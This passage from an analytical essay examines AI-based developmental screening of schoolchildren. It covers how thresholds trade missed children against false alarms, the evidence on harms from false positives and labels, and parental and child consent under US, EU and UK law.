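Every threshold implies a judgment about how bad it is to miss a child compared with raising a false alarm, whether or not anyone has discussed it. A district that flags children at a 25% probability of having a need is treating a missed child as three times as bad as a false alarm. The district has a reason to set the threshold high because it pays for the evaluations that follow, whereas a company setting the threshold does not. *Rapid-cycle systems modeling to support evidence-informed decision-making during system-wide implementation* (Sheldrick, Cruden and colleagues, 2021) describes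 this tension in interviews with American officials who were planning trauma screening for foster children. Some officials considered setting thresholds according to how many children local services could treat. One said that the developer of their screening tool wanted much lower thresholds.

Both mistakes mostly harm children and their parents, so they should have a say in how to weigh them. A school board or state agency could set the ratio in public, after hearing from parents and the specialists who do the evaluations. Most people would find it easier to choose between options such as "60 children found and 93 false alarms" and "42 found and 18 false alarms" than to say whether a miss is five or nine times as bad as a false alarm. The company should have to provide the counts for each option.

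Complaints are a poor guide to the right balance between false alarms and missed children. In the simulation by Sheldrick and colleagues, doctors raise their threshold when they learn of an unnecessary referral and lower it when they learn of a missed child, which can take much longer. Schools are likely to have the same problem, since a parent may complain about a false alarm within weeks, while a missed child's difficulties may take years to become obvious.

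### When evaluators can't see every flagged child

Suppose the district's specialists can evaluate 60 children a year. A single assessment flags 153 children, of whom 60 have the disorder, so the specialists could see all 60 within a year if there were no false alarms. If they see the flagged children in random order, only about 23 of the 60 they evaluate in the first year will have the disorder, and more than half of the children the software correctly flagged will still be waiting. If each new class also produces 153 flags, the waiting list will grow by 93 children a year.

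Flagging on any positive result makes this much worse. If errors are independent, the software flags all 70 children with the disorder, but it flags 640 children in total. In a year, the specialists would reach only about seven of the children with the disorder, compared with about 35 under the three-positive rule. Flagging on any positive result therefore gets the fewest children with the disorder evaluated, even though it flags all of them. It also delays evaluations for children outside the programme, such as a child whose mother asked the school for one because she was worried.

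A stricter threshold would shorten the queue. If the software flagged only the 60 children with the highest scores on a single assessment, about 42 of them would have the disorder, again assuming bell curves of equal width. The specialists would see nearly twice as many affected children as if they took the 153 in random order. But 28 children with the disorder would not be flagged, and nobody would know they had been missed. The specialists could instead evaluate the highest-scoring children first and keep the others on the list. They would still help the same 42 in the first year, and the district could tell from the length of the list how many more specialists it needs.

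Sheldrick and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they simulated the foster-care programme. A higher threshold could shorten waiting lists, but fewer children received treatment. Waiting lists also formed during the first two simulated years because the services hired staff only after demand had risen. Missed appointments lengthened them, since each one used up a specialist's hour and put the child back in the queue. To avoid those early waiting lists, a district would have to hire specialists before it switched the software on.

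### A questionnaire in its validation study and in routine care

The M-CHAT-R/F autism questionnaire has two stages. A parent answers questions about the child, and if the answers suggest a raised likelihood of autism, someone interviews the parent about them. In *Validation of the modified checklist for Autism in toddlers, revised with follow-up* (2014), researchers screened 16,071 toddlers at check-ups in Atlanta and Connecticut. Children who still screened positive after the interview had a 47.5% chance of an autism diagnosis, so slightly more than half of these positive results were false alarms for autism.

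The interview removed more than four-fifths of the false alarms in a later study of 11,190 screenings. *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers* reports that 459 children were positive on the questionnaire alone and 33 of them turned out to have autism, a positive predictive value of 7%. The interview cut the positives to 105 and kept all 33, which raised the value to 31%. It probably helped because it was a different kind of check. A parent who has misunderstood a question may give the same wrong answer next month, but an interviewer can ask for an example and find the mistake. For classroom software, a conversation with a parent or a test in the child's first language might likewise remove lasting errors that more recordings would not.

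Results in routine care are usually worse. In *Accuracy of Autism Screening in a Large Pediatric Network*, Guthrie, Wallis and colleagues followed 25,999 children in the Philadelphia area until they were between four and eight. The clinics used an older version of the screening questionnaire, the M-CHAT/F. It identified only 38.8% of the children later diagnosed with autism. Only 14.6% of its positive results were correct, and among girls only 7.7% were.

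The two studies' results differ partly because the test version changed, and partly because Guthrie and colleagues counted missed children more fully by also following those who had passed. Clinics also don't always use a test as intended. Kurmashev and Karaieva describe another health system, with 36,233 toddlers, where staff routinely skipped the follow-up interview. Sensitivity there was 33.1% and the positive predictive value was 17.8%. They also cite a 2026 review of six studies of the newer M-CHAT-R/F, which found a persistently low positive predictive value.

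The base rate explains some of the variation. *Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers in a Neonatal High-Risk Population* reports on children born very early or with serious medical problems. Specificity was lower than in Philadelphia, at 91.2%, yet 31.4% of positive results were correct, because autism was nearly three times as common in this group. A much larger share of a tool's positive results can therefore be correct in a specialist clinic than in an ordinary school, even if the tool is no more accurate there.

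An AI tool could find more autistic children than the questionnaire and also cause more false alarms. In Philadelphia, 2.2% of children had autism. Per 1,000 children, the questionnaire correctly flagged about nine and falsely flagged about 50. If SenseToKnow had the same accuracy in Philadelphia that Arslan and Gül report (87.8% sensitivity and 80.8% specificity), using the app once per child would correctly flag about 19 and falsely flag about 188. It would find about twice as many autistic children as the questionnaire and produce nearly four times as many false alarms.

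Many of those false alarms might still be useful, as supporters of early screening argue. In the M-CHAT-R/F validation study, 94.6% of the children who still screened positive after the interview had autism or some other developmental delay or concern. So about nine in ten of the children wrongly flagged for autism had another delay or concern, although a "concern" can be much milder than a diagnosis. In a study that Kurmashev and Karaieva cite, 18% of children who failed at least one autism screen later received an autism diagnosis and 59% received another neurodevelopmental diagnosis.

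That reassurance does not apply to the extra false alarms that repetition creates. Children who remain positive after a questionnaire and an interview have shown signs that worried both a parent and an interviewer, whereas a rule that flags any positive result in nine assessments picks up hundreds of children who simply had a bad day. Developmental and behavioural conditions affect up to 20% of children, according to Sheldrick and colleagues. In the group of 1,000, that is at most 200 children, made up of the 70 with the language disorder and 130 of the other 930. If the 570 false alarms were spread at random among those 930, only about 80 would be for children with another developmental or behavioural condition, and the other 490 would be for children with none.

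## What a false alarm does to a child

How much a false alarm harms a child depends mainly on what the school does next. It could give the 490 wrongly flagged children in the example above extra reading practice, send them all to a specialist, or only put a note in their files. Researchers have barely studied children wrongly flagged by classroom software, so most of the evidence comes from related fields such as newborn blood tests, dropout prediction and student safety monitoring.

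### Worry at home

A flag will probably affect a five-year-old first through her parents. The best evidence on how parents react comes from newborn screening, in which a laboratory tests a few drops of a baby's blood for rare, serious diseases. *Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Newborn Screening Results* (Chudleigh and Holder, 2024) reviewed 24 papers on families whose babies tested positive for a disease they did not have.

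Waiting for the second test is often miserable. Parents in one American study called it "nightmarish", and nearly two-thirds of the mothers in a small British study remembered it as difficult. Most parents feel relieved when the second test comes back clear, but findings differ on whether some of the distress lasts. The table shows five studies that compared parents after a false alarm with other parents.

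| Country and disease | Families compared | Time after screening | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, cystic fibrosis | 134 mothers and a control group | Up to about a year | No difference in anxiety or distress |
| Netherlands, cystic fibrosis | 62 parents and 146 controls | 6 months | No difference in anxiety or depression |
| US, metabolic diseases | Families of 94 children and 81 controls | 6 months | More parenting stress among mothers |
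| US, metabolic diseases | Families of 173 children and 67 controls | 6 months | More parenting stress |
| Netherlands, all screened diseases | 14 parents and 116 controls | 4 months | More negative emotions |

The two American studies are about twenty years old. Chudleigh and Holder suggest that parents may now cope better because hospitals explain the results better. The most recent study in the table, from 2024, suggests otherwise, but only 14 of its parents had received a false alarm. Questionnaires may also miss some distress, since the Canadian mothers described distress in interviews even though their scores looked normal.

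Worry seems to last longer when the second test leaves something unresolved. *Psychosocial Issues Related to Newborn Screening* describes a French study in which some parents were still anxious after two years because their babies, though healthy, carried one copy of a cystic fibrosis gene. Parents whose babies did not carry the gene no longer had concerns.

Some families also see doctors more often. A Canadian study of health records found that repeated outpatient visits and hospital stays were more common among 1,564 babies who had a false alarm for cystic fibrosis than among 6,256 who had tested negative. *Psychological Effects of False-Positive Results in Expanded Newborn Screening in China* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2012), a smaller study, found that 21% of mothers thought their child needed extra care after a false alarm, compared with 5% of other mothers. But worry may not fully explain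 the extra visits, because babies who are already unwell may be more likely to have a false alarm. An American study of 818 wrongly flagged babies found extra urgent visits only among those born early.

Schools can learn from how hospitals tell parents about false alarms. In an early American study of 104 families, the six parents who still feared that their child had cystic fibrosis had all received the reassuring result by telephone. *Parental Views on the Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Results Following Newborn Screening* reports that some English parents remained worried after their babies had a false alarm for a severe immune disorder, and that a lack of after-care made this worse. A school would repeat both mistakes if it sent parents an automated message that their child is "at risk" and gave them nobody to ring about it.

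A developmental flag might cause more distress than a newborn one, or less. A possible language disorder is much less frightening than a disease that could kill a baby. But families with a newborn usually get an answer within weeks, whereas a developmental evaluation can take months to arrange and may end with advice to wait and see how the child does next year. In its statement on speech and language screening, the US Preventive Services Task Force lists anxiety, further testing and labelling as possible harms, but it found no studies of any of them.

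### Unneeded evaluations

Even when a false alarm doesn't worry parents, they still have to take the child to an appointment. Connecticut Children's, a children's hospital, lists transport, lost working hours and expense among the burdens of referring too many children, along with the extra load on overstretched evaluation services. According to The Transmitter's figures, false positives in the Philadelphia autism study could have sent 789 families to an evaluation for a condition their child did not have, though many probably never went to one.

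A specialist's evaluation can also be wrong. In 2016 the Task Force worried that false positives might lead to misdiagnosis and unnecessary therapy, although it judged the harms of autism screening to be small overall. Misdiagnosis is hard to count because when a specialist wrongly confirms a flag, the child gets a diagnosis and the flag is counted as correct, which raises the software's measured accuracy.

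### Lower expectations at school

Teachers may expect less of a child once they know about a flag. Researchers usually study this by describing an imaginary pupil to teachers and telling only some of them that the pupil has a diagnosis. *Effects of Diagnostic Labels for Students With Learning Problems* (Kashikar, Lüke and Grosche, 2025) used this method with 413 German teachers. All of them read the same account of a pupil who was struggling at school. For some, chosen at random, the account added that the pupil had a "learning disability", and for others "special learning needs", now the official German term for the same thing.

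Of the teachers who saw no label, 27% recommended a special school, compared with 49% of those who remembered reading "learning disability". Those who remembered the label also expected the pupil to leave school with a lower qualification. This comparison may exaggerate the label's effect, because teachers who remembered it could have differed from those who forgot it. Among all teachers who received either label, whether or not they remembered it, about 39% recommended a special school, 12 points more than among those who saw no label.

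Other judgements hardly changed. Teachers did not rate the labelled pupil as less competent or choose easier mathematics tasks for them. The label's wording also seemed to matter, as teachers who remembered "special learning needs" were keener to improve the pupil's performance than those who remembered "learning disability".

Older experiments mostly found an effect in the same direction, though some found none. A meta-analysis that Kashikar and colleagues cite combined 60 experiments from 1962 to 2021, with 8,295 participants. On average, people rated a labelled child 0.42 standard deviations lower than an unlabelled one, which would put a typical labelled child below about two-thirds of unlabelled children. The true average effect is probably smaller, because there are signs that studies without an effect went unpublished, and newer experiments have found weaker effects.

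The effect was three times as large (1.26) when participants knew nothing about the child except the label. A note in a child's file might therefore do more damage when the child is about to change schools than when the teacher has taught the child for months.

The results of these experiments can't be applied directly to flags, because the experiments used diagnoses, which carry more authority, and often described children with obvious difficulties. A wrongly flagged child may be doing well in class, and her teacher may ignore the software.

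Lower expectations harm a child only if they change how adults treat her and she does worse as a result. The best-known evidence that expectations can affect progress is a study published in 1968, in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, in fact picked at random, were about to make unusual progress. Those pupils went on to gain more on tests than others did. Later research has had mixed results, especially on low expectations. Researchers can't ethically tell teachers that promising children are weak, so they mostly have to observe ordinary classrooms, where a teacher may expect little of a pupil for good reasons.

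### Wisconsin's "high risk" label

In 2012 Wisconsin introduced the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated whether pupils in grades five to eight would finish high school on time. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income and race, and labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk. High-school counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth graders to help first.

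*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analysed nearly a decade of the system's predictions. The system labelled about 11% of pupils high risk, or roughly 7,000 in each year group. Just under 70% of them, nearly 5,000, graduated on time. Some may have graduated on time because the label brought them help, so these may not all have been false alarms, but many must have been.

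Perdomo and colleagues estimated the label's effect by comparing pupils just on either side of the system's cut-off, who had almost identical scores but were labelled either "high risk" or "moderate". Any sudden jump in graduation at the cut-off is therefore likely to be an effect of the label and whatever schools did because of it. Among 1,888 pupils close to the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect.

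This result is better evidence against harm than for benefit. Most pupils near the cut-off were going to graduate anyway, so if the label had discouraged many of them, the graduation rate should have fallen. A net fall of much more than two percentage points looks unlikely. But gains for some pupils could have hidden harm to others, and pupils can graduate on time even after four years of teachers expecting too little of them.

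The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) presents students' reactions to the news site's investigation of the system. The investigation found that false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic students than for white students, and that the labels might be influencing how teachers saw students of colour. Perdomo and colleagues, however, found that the scores were more accurate for non-white students, and calculated that schools working down the list would reach white students before equally at-risk non-white students.

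Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Suppose the system assesses 1,000 white and 1,000 Black students, who graduate on time at Wisconsin's actual rates of about 94% and 75%. It flags 50 of the white students, of whom 35 graduate on time, and 400 of the Black students, of whom 200 do (the numbers of flags are invented). Flags are then right more often for Black students, at 50% compared with 30% for white students. Yet the system has wrongly flagged 27% of the Black students who graduate on time and only 4% of the white ones. A company could truthfully advertise that its flags are most accurate for Black children, even though it wrongly flags far more of them.

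The department defended the system by saying that schools have to identify students before they can help them. PBS Wisconsin quoted it as saying, "I wish we didn't need a label to open those doors". In the same broadcast, the reporter Todd Feathers said that none of the students he interviewed had known the system existed. Students who didn't know about their label can't have been discouraged by it, so any harm to them would have come through the adults who did know.

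One former Milwaukee student told The Markup that the state should use the predictions to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling children. Perdomo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and information about schools and districts identified students who needed help about as well as individual scores did. Helping whole schools would avoid falsely labelling anyone. This would work less well for a condition such as developmental language disorder, which is not concentrated in a few schools.

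### Discipline, police and hospital

There is little sign that early-warning flags lead to more punishment. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. Using such a system for a year slightly reduced chronic absence and did not change the number of students suspended. Student safety monitoring has had much harsher consequences.

In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) analysed alerts from Gaggle in Lawrence, Kansas, where the software flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. Most of these mistakes probably caused students little more than embarrassment. The principal's office called in photography students over suspected nudity in their pictures, and they had to produce their own copies to prove the software wrong.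 Another student set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led the authorities to hospitalise children involuntarily for mental health examinations 72 times, or about once for every seven alerts. Some of these children may have been in real danger, and the figures don't show how many. But hospitalising a child by mistake is serious. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

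The worst case Lurye describes is from Tennessee. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl's friends had been teasing her about her tan by calling her Mexican, and she replied in a school chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. The software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. The software had correctly detected violent words but could not distinguish a joke from a threat, and a new state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately.

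Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment". Officials in Lawrence said Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a school board member, Anne Costello, said the trade-off was for the greater good. The district also adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts. If even a few of those threats were real and nobody else would have noticed them, hundreds of mistaken alerts about homework could be justified. A group of Lawrence students disagreed and sued the district over the monitoring in 2025.

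Most of this does not carry over to developmental screening. Unlike a possible suicide, a possible language disorder can wait until the school has talked with the child's mother, and it gives no one a reason to involve the police. The false alarm rate in Lawrence doesn't carry over either, because it depends on Gaggle's settings and on what teenagers write. But in both cases, the company can't control what happens after its software issues a flag. Patterson's defence of Gaggle is reasonable, but it means that a school buying a screener can't rely on the maker's intentions and has to decide in advance what each flag may lead to.

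### When a flag leads only to extra help

Supporters of early screening can reply that none of this need happen to a six-year-old whose flag leads to half an hour of reading practice a week. If she didn't need the practice, she has lost a little time and may read slightly better. But she may well have needed it. In an older American study of 512 children, 70% of those wrongly flagged by a developmental screen scored in the bottom quarter on at least one test of skills such as language or academic achievement, compared with 29% of those who had correctly passed.

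This is a good reply, and it justifies flagging children for extra practice on weaker evidence than schools would need to refer them for evaluation. Practice is also easy to stop. If the child is doing well by Christmas, the teacher can end it without arranging an appointment or undoing a diagnosis.

The practice still takes staff time if a person provides it. Half an hour a week comes to 18 hours over a 36-week school year. In the earlier example of a single assessment, one-to-one practice would take nearly 1,700 hours for the 93 wrongly flagged children, compared with about 1,100 for the 60 correctly flagged ones. Software could provide the practice more cheaply, but if the child practices on a system such as Amira, a false alarm also leads to more recordings of the child. A school also labels the children if it describes the sessions as help for "children at risk of a language disorder."

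If a false alarm does almost no harm, a school may not need to flag anyone. A child who passes the test in the same example still has about a 1.2% chance of having the disorder. By the earlier threshold formula, if missing a child is more than about 80 times as bad as giving unneeded practice, the school should give the whole class the practice. The software is most useful for deciding who gets help that is scarce or burdensome, which is also where false alarms matter most.

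Prediction can be worthwhile when it comes with a definite offer of substantial help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The students were adults and the programme's main purpose was to advise them, so we can infer little from the result about labelling children.

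### The missing follow-up study

The evidence supports judging a false alarm by the action that follows it. A few weeks of practice are probably harmless, a long wait for an evaluation is a burden, and an unexplained label can harm a child without anyone noticing. The evidence does not include a study that follows children who were flagged by a developmental screener and then cleared by a full evaluation.

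Comparing wrongly flagged children with children who were never flagged would not be enough to show the effect of a false alarm, because wrongly flagged children tend to have weaker skills to begin with. Researchers could use the Wisconsin method and compare children just above and just below the threshold. They could also decide at random whether a flagged child's teacher hears about the flag before the evaluation or hears only the result afterwards. Every flagged child would still get a prompt evaluation, so no child would lose help.

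The researchers would need to ask parents about their worries soon after the flag and again a year or two later. They would also need to track teachers' expectations, the children's reading and language, and whether the flag was still on file. They would need about 390 cleared children in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. With a screener like the one in the example, that means assessing about 8,500 kindergartners and fully evaluating about 1,300. A state that screens every child anyway would mainly pay extra for the evaluations and for staying in touch with the families.

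## Whether parents and children can give real consent

A parent who lets software assess her child accepts the risk of a false alarm on the child's behalf, usually without knowing how large that risk is. Her consent is valid only if she has the relevant information, understands it, is free to refuse and can withdraw her consent later. Continuous assessment makes these conditions harder to meet, especially in a school that the child must attend by law.

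The Guam Department of Education's *Full Informed Consent for Mental Health or Psychological Screening* (2025) shows how much a school can tell parents. The form calls for the intended use of the results and for journal citations showing that replicated studies have found the test reliable and valid. A school could not honestly complete it for most of the AI autism tools described earlier, because researchers have never tested them on a second group of children. A parent also needs to know how often the software will score her child and how many worrying scores raise a flag, and an accuracy figure such as "90% accurate" includes neither.

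Understanding is harder to ensure, and a signed consent form is poor evidence of it. A mother can know nearly everything about a sentence-recall test before her daughter takes it, but nobody can tell her at the start of the school year what a year of classroom audio will contain, or what next year's version of the software will be able to infer from it.

A parent's freedom to refuse depends on what happens if she does. Her child can't walk out of class, and most families can't easily change schools. She may worry about annoying the teacher or losing her child's place in the reading group. The Utah Code bars school districts from rewarding pupils who take part in a psychological test or survey and from penalising those who don't. This addresses deliberate pressure, but it doesn't help a parent whose school offers extra help only to children the software has flagged.

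Withdrawing consent is effective for future recordings but much less so for past ones. The Guam form lets parents withdraw at any time in writing, and a school can stop recording a child the same day. However, Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026), in *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*, point out that a trained language model may hold user data spread across its parameters, with no separate record to delete. The same problem can arise with a speech model. Withdrawal also cannot make a teacher forget a flag she has already read.

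Schools don't ask permission for spelling tests, and they could hardly function if they did. The case for consent therefore has to rest on how this software differs from ordinary schoolwork, such as in the sensitivity of what it infers or the amount it records. Under American law, whether consent is required depends mostly on how sensitive the information is.

### What an American school has to ask

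The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, the federal special-education law, requires American schools to get parental consent before a child's first evaluation. Since 2004 it has exempted screening "by a teacher or specialist to determine appropriate instructional strategies". Software fits this exception in some uses. If a teacher runs a reading test and uses the results to choose which sounds to practise next, the software is a marking aid. An autism flag is different because it helps decide who should be evaluated for a disability, not how to teach the curriculum. It is also doubtful that a teacher is doing the screening if AI both scores and supervises the test, as Amira's maker advertises.

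Another exception, which may matter more in practice, is that schools don't need consent for a test they give to every child, unless they ask all parents for it. A test that a whole class takes each term would qualify. It is less clear whether monthly tests for weak readers alone would qualify, since the school has singled those children out. A parent could call these tests the start of an evaluation, and the school would answer that they guide its teaching.

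State law can settle some questions about consent. California schools must screen every child from kindergarten to second grade each year unless a parent opts out in writing, according to the California Department of Education's *Screening for Risk of Reading Difficulties FAQs*. Schools must give parents at least 15 days' notice and report the results within 45 days. They may use a result to recommend further assessment, but not to identify a child as disabled or for any other high-stakes purpose. These limits make an opt-out easier to defend, because the school cannot do very much even if a parent misses the notice.

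The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires a school to get a parent's consent before disclosing a child's records. But a school may share records without consent with a contractor it treats as a "school official". The contractor must do work that employees would otherwise do, have a legitimate educational interest in the records, and stay under the school's direct control in how it uses and keeps them. The contractor may not pass the records on freely or use them for other purposes. Using recordings of a child to score a reading test fits these conditions well, but using them to train a product that the company sells to other districts fits much less well.

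FERPA has two other weaknesses as a consent law. It mainly governs records and their disclosure, so it doesn't determine whether a school should record a child. Parents also can't sue a school for breaking it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* explains. They can only complain to the Education Department's Student Privacy Policy Office.

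The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires commercial online services to get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting personal information, including voice recordings, from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has long advised that a school may consent in the parents' place if the company uses the information only for the school's educational purposes.

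The Commission amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule now covers biometric identifiers such as voiceprints. It also requires separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Commission said that disclosing information to train AI is not integral. However, the separate consent requirement doesn't apply when a company trains its own model on recordings it already holds, because it isn't disclosing them to anyone.

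The Commission had also proposed writing schools' power to consent into the rule. It dropped the idea, partly because the Education Department was planning to revise its FERPA regulations. As of August 2026, the department had not yet issued the revised regulations, according to *The Federal Update* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm The Bruman Group. Schools therefore still rely on informal guidance when they consent on behalf of millions of parents.

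### The Education Department's letter of 26 August 2026

The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA) has the strongest consent requirement of any federal law. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of pupil rights*, a school needs a parent's consent before it can require a pupil "to submit to a survey, analysis, or evaluation" that reveals certain sensitive information, including political beliefs, sexual behaviour and "mental or psychological problems".

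Schools have usually read the word "require" narrowly. The Oklahoma State Department of Education tells them to get written consent for required surveys, but only to notify parents directly about voluntary ones. In its *Annual PPRA Notification (School Year 2025-26)*, NYC Public Schools likewise promises parents the right to consent in writing before any "mandatory" survey. A school that called its screening optional could therefore let parents opt out instead of getting their written consent.

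In its annual privacy letter to school leaders, the Education Department said it would treat every mental health screening as required, even if the school presents it as optional, because pupils don't feel free to refuse (Modan, 2026). The letter explains that a pupil's choice can reflect "peer pressure, fear of repercussions for not participating", a wish to please a favourite teacher, or simply the authority of the adult who is asking (Deseret News, 2026). Schools must therefore get parents' written consent beforehand, rather than just letting them opt out. According to the Bruman Group, the Department applies this to any survey in a school that gets federal money, whoever pays for the survey.

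This is a convincing description of how children behave but a weaker reading of the statute. If every survey that a school official gives is "required", the separate rules for voluntary surveys cover almost nothing. Only a month earlier, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) had itself described the PPRA as giving parents "notice and opt-out rights". AESA, an association of regional school agencies, called the new interpretation a notable change.

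The administration has nevertheless been enforcing it. *Trump administration threatens federal funds over mental health screenings* (Modan, 2026) describes an October letter in which the Justice and Education departments warned state attorneys general about "patterns of noncompliance". On 2 December, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote that parents must give permission for surveys that reveal sensitive information. *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents* (Lumpkin, 2026) notes that such opinions aren't binding, though they signal what the department will argue in court. As that headline suggests, the enforcement is largely about gender identity, so speech software may not be a priority.

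The clearest conflict so far is in Illinois. From the 2027–28 school year, state law will require districts to offer yearly mental health screening in grades 3 to 12, with model procedures that include an opt-out. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, argued in its *Illinois Mental Health Screening Law Letter* (2025) that this violates the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA). Barker (2026) reported in *Trump administration demands Illinois change school mental health screening policies* that by early November 2026 the administration had given the state a deadline to change its policies.

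### Whether passive analysis of speech or behaviour counts

All of this concerns questions that pupils answer, so it is unclear whether the PPRA covers software that only listens to children play.

The statute's wording favours parents. It covers a survey or "analysis" that "reveals" certain information, and software can reveal information without asking a question. The Department's concern about pressure also applies more strongly, since a child who doesn't know about a microphone can't refuse. A company could reply that the letter is about tests that question pupils. Franczek's *ISBE and U.S. Department of Education Guidance on Student Mental Health Screenings*, a law firm's summary, describes the letter as covering instruments that "inquire about" emotional well-being, depression, social functioning and similar topics.

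Even if listening counts as analysis, a developmental need may not be a "mental or psychological problem". The table gives the most plausible reading for different tools. No court has settled these cases, and several are debatable.

| Tool | Does the PPRA's written-consent rule apply, on the Department's reading? |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire about worry or low mood | Yes |
| Video software that estimates the likelihood of autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | Probably, if passive analysis counts |
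| Sensors that look for children who often play alone | Arguably, since this concerns social functioning |
| Sentence-recall test for a language disorder | Probably not |
| Reading test that also screens for dyslexia | Probably not |

Some states have gone further. The Network for Public Health Law's *State Legal Requirements for Parental Consent for School Based Surveys* (2025) lists a 2023 Indiana law covering any personal analysis that "reveals, identifies, collects, maintains" a student's habits or traits, among other things. A classroom monitor would very likely fit that description. An Idaho law from the same year explicitly covers screening, but only screening outside the curriculum on subjects such as mental or psychological problems.

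Under federal law, whether a school needs a parent's consent depends mostly on the subject being assessed and little on how much the school records. A ten-question form about mood needs a parent's signature, while a year of classroom audio may not, provided the school uses it only to assess reading and speech.

### When consent can't be valid

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given. Consent is unlikely to be free when there is a clear imbalance of power between the school and the family, particularly if the school is a public authority.

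In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) because an upper secondary school there had tried out facial recognition for a few weeks to register the attendance of 22 pupils. Their guardians had agreed, and families could decline, but the authority decided that the consent was invalid because pupils depend on their school. It also decided that the school could have taken attendance in a less intrusive way.

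The decision means that a European school in a similar situation can't use a signed consent form as its legal basis for monitoring a child's development. The school could still monitor children on another legal basis, normally a task that the law gives it, but it would have to show that the monitoring was necessary and proportionate. Information about a possible disorder is health data, which has extra protection. When a school relies on a task set by law, the legislature makes the main decision instead of each family, and people can argue about it in public. A family may then have no veto unless the law provides one, so Europe's stricter view of consent doesn't automatically give parents more power.

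A school can still ask families for permission and respect their answers. This can be a useful safeguard even where permission isn't a legal basis.

The United Kingdom kept most of the GDPR after leaving the European Union, and British schools usually rely on their legal duties rather than consent to process pupils' data. Addae and colleagues describe the Age-Appropriate Design Code, a statutory code for online services that children are likely to use. It calls for high privacy settings by default and for putting the child's best interests first. But the code is not aimed at schools, and a company that processes data purely on a school's instructions can fall outside it.

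A narrower British law is more useful as a model. Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, a school in England or Wales needs a parent's written consent to identify children by fingerprint or face, for example when they pay for lunch. If the other parent objects in writing, the school can't go ahead. A child of any age can also refuse, even if her parents consent, and the school must then offer a reasonable alternative. The Act covers only systems that identify people, so it doesn't give a child the right to refuse software that assesses her speech.

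### What a child can agree to

A child's assent can't replace a parent's permission, but it reflects how the child feels about the assessment while it is happening, which the parent can't judge from home.

A four-year-old can probably grasp that a device is listening to her, but she is much less likely to understand that strangers might hear the recording later. Oh and colleagues cite earlier research on internet-connected toys in which children may not have understood that others could access what they said to the toys. Older children find it easier to picture an unseen listener, but may still not realise that software can estimate the likelihood of a disorder from the way they talk. Addae and colleagues note that consent under Canada's privacy law depends on a child's maturity and ability to understand, rather than on a fixed age. This approach suits schools better than an age cutoff, though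 it takes more work.

An assessor should show a four-year-old the microphone, play back a few seconds of her voice and let her switch it off. The assessor can then ask whether she would like to do the listening game or draw. Drawing has to be a real choice, so the teacher should not look disappointed if she picks it. Because a small child may not say no in words, turning away or falling silent should count as a refusal for that day. These steps are practical for a 15-minute test but almost impossible for a microphone that runs all term. A light that shows when the microphone is on would help a little, as would a corner of the room where it never records.

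A fourteen-year-old can understand a proper explanation of the software, including what it infers, how often it is wrong and who will see the results. She should be able to ask questions and refuse in private, away from classmates and preferably with someone who doesn't mark her work. She should also see any flags the software assigns her. The Wisconsin students could not agree to or refuse their dropout labels because they had never heard of them.

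American law gives students under 18 little power of their own. Cody Venzke told a U.S. House committee in written testimony that privacy rights under FERPA and the PPRA pass from parents to students at 18, but that FERPA lets schools give students more rights than it requires. A school could therefore adopt the British rule on its own and treat a teenager's refusal as final.

If a parent agrees and the child refuses, the school should normally stop continuous monitoring, because a scheduled test can provide most of the same information with less intrusion. If a small child refuses that test too, the school should try again another day. She may have refused only because she was tired, and she could miss out on help she needs if the school treats her refusal as final.

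The opposite case is harder. Suppose a fourteen-year-old thinks she may be dyslexic and wants an assessment, but her parents refuse. Recording her against their wishes would undermine family permission altogether. Her teachers can still adapt their teaching to what they see in class. If they suspect a disability, the special-education law allows but doesn't require the district to seek a full evaluation through mediation or a formal hearing. Both processes are slow, but in each an independent person hears both sides.

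### Opt-in, opt-out and the letter nobody reads

Many parents neither agree nor refuse, because they never see the consent letter, can't read it or forget to answer. California requires schools to translate their notices only into languages that at least 15% of pupils speak as their main language. A family with a rarer language may get a letter in English, so their child would be monitored without her parents' knowledge under an opt-out system and might miss out on help under an opt-in system.

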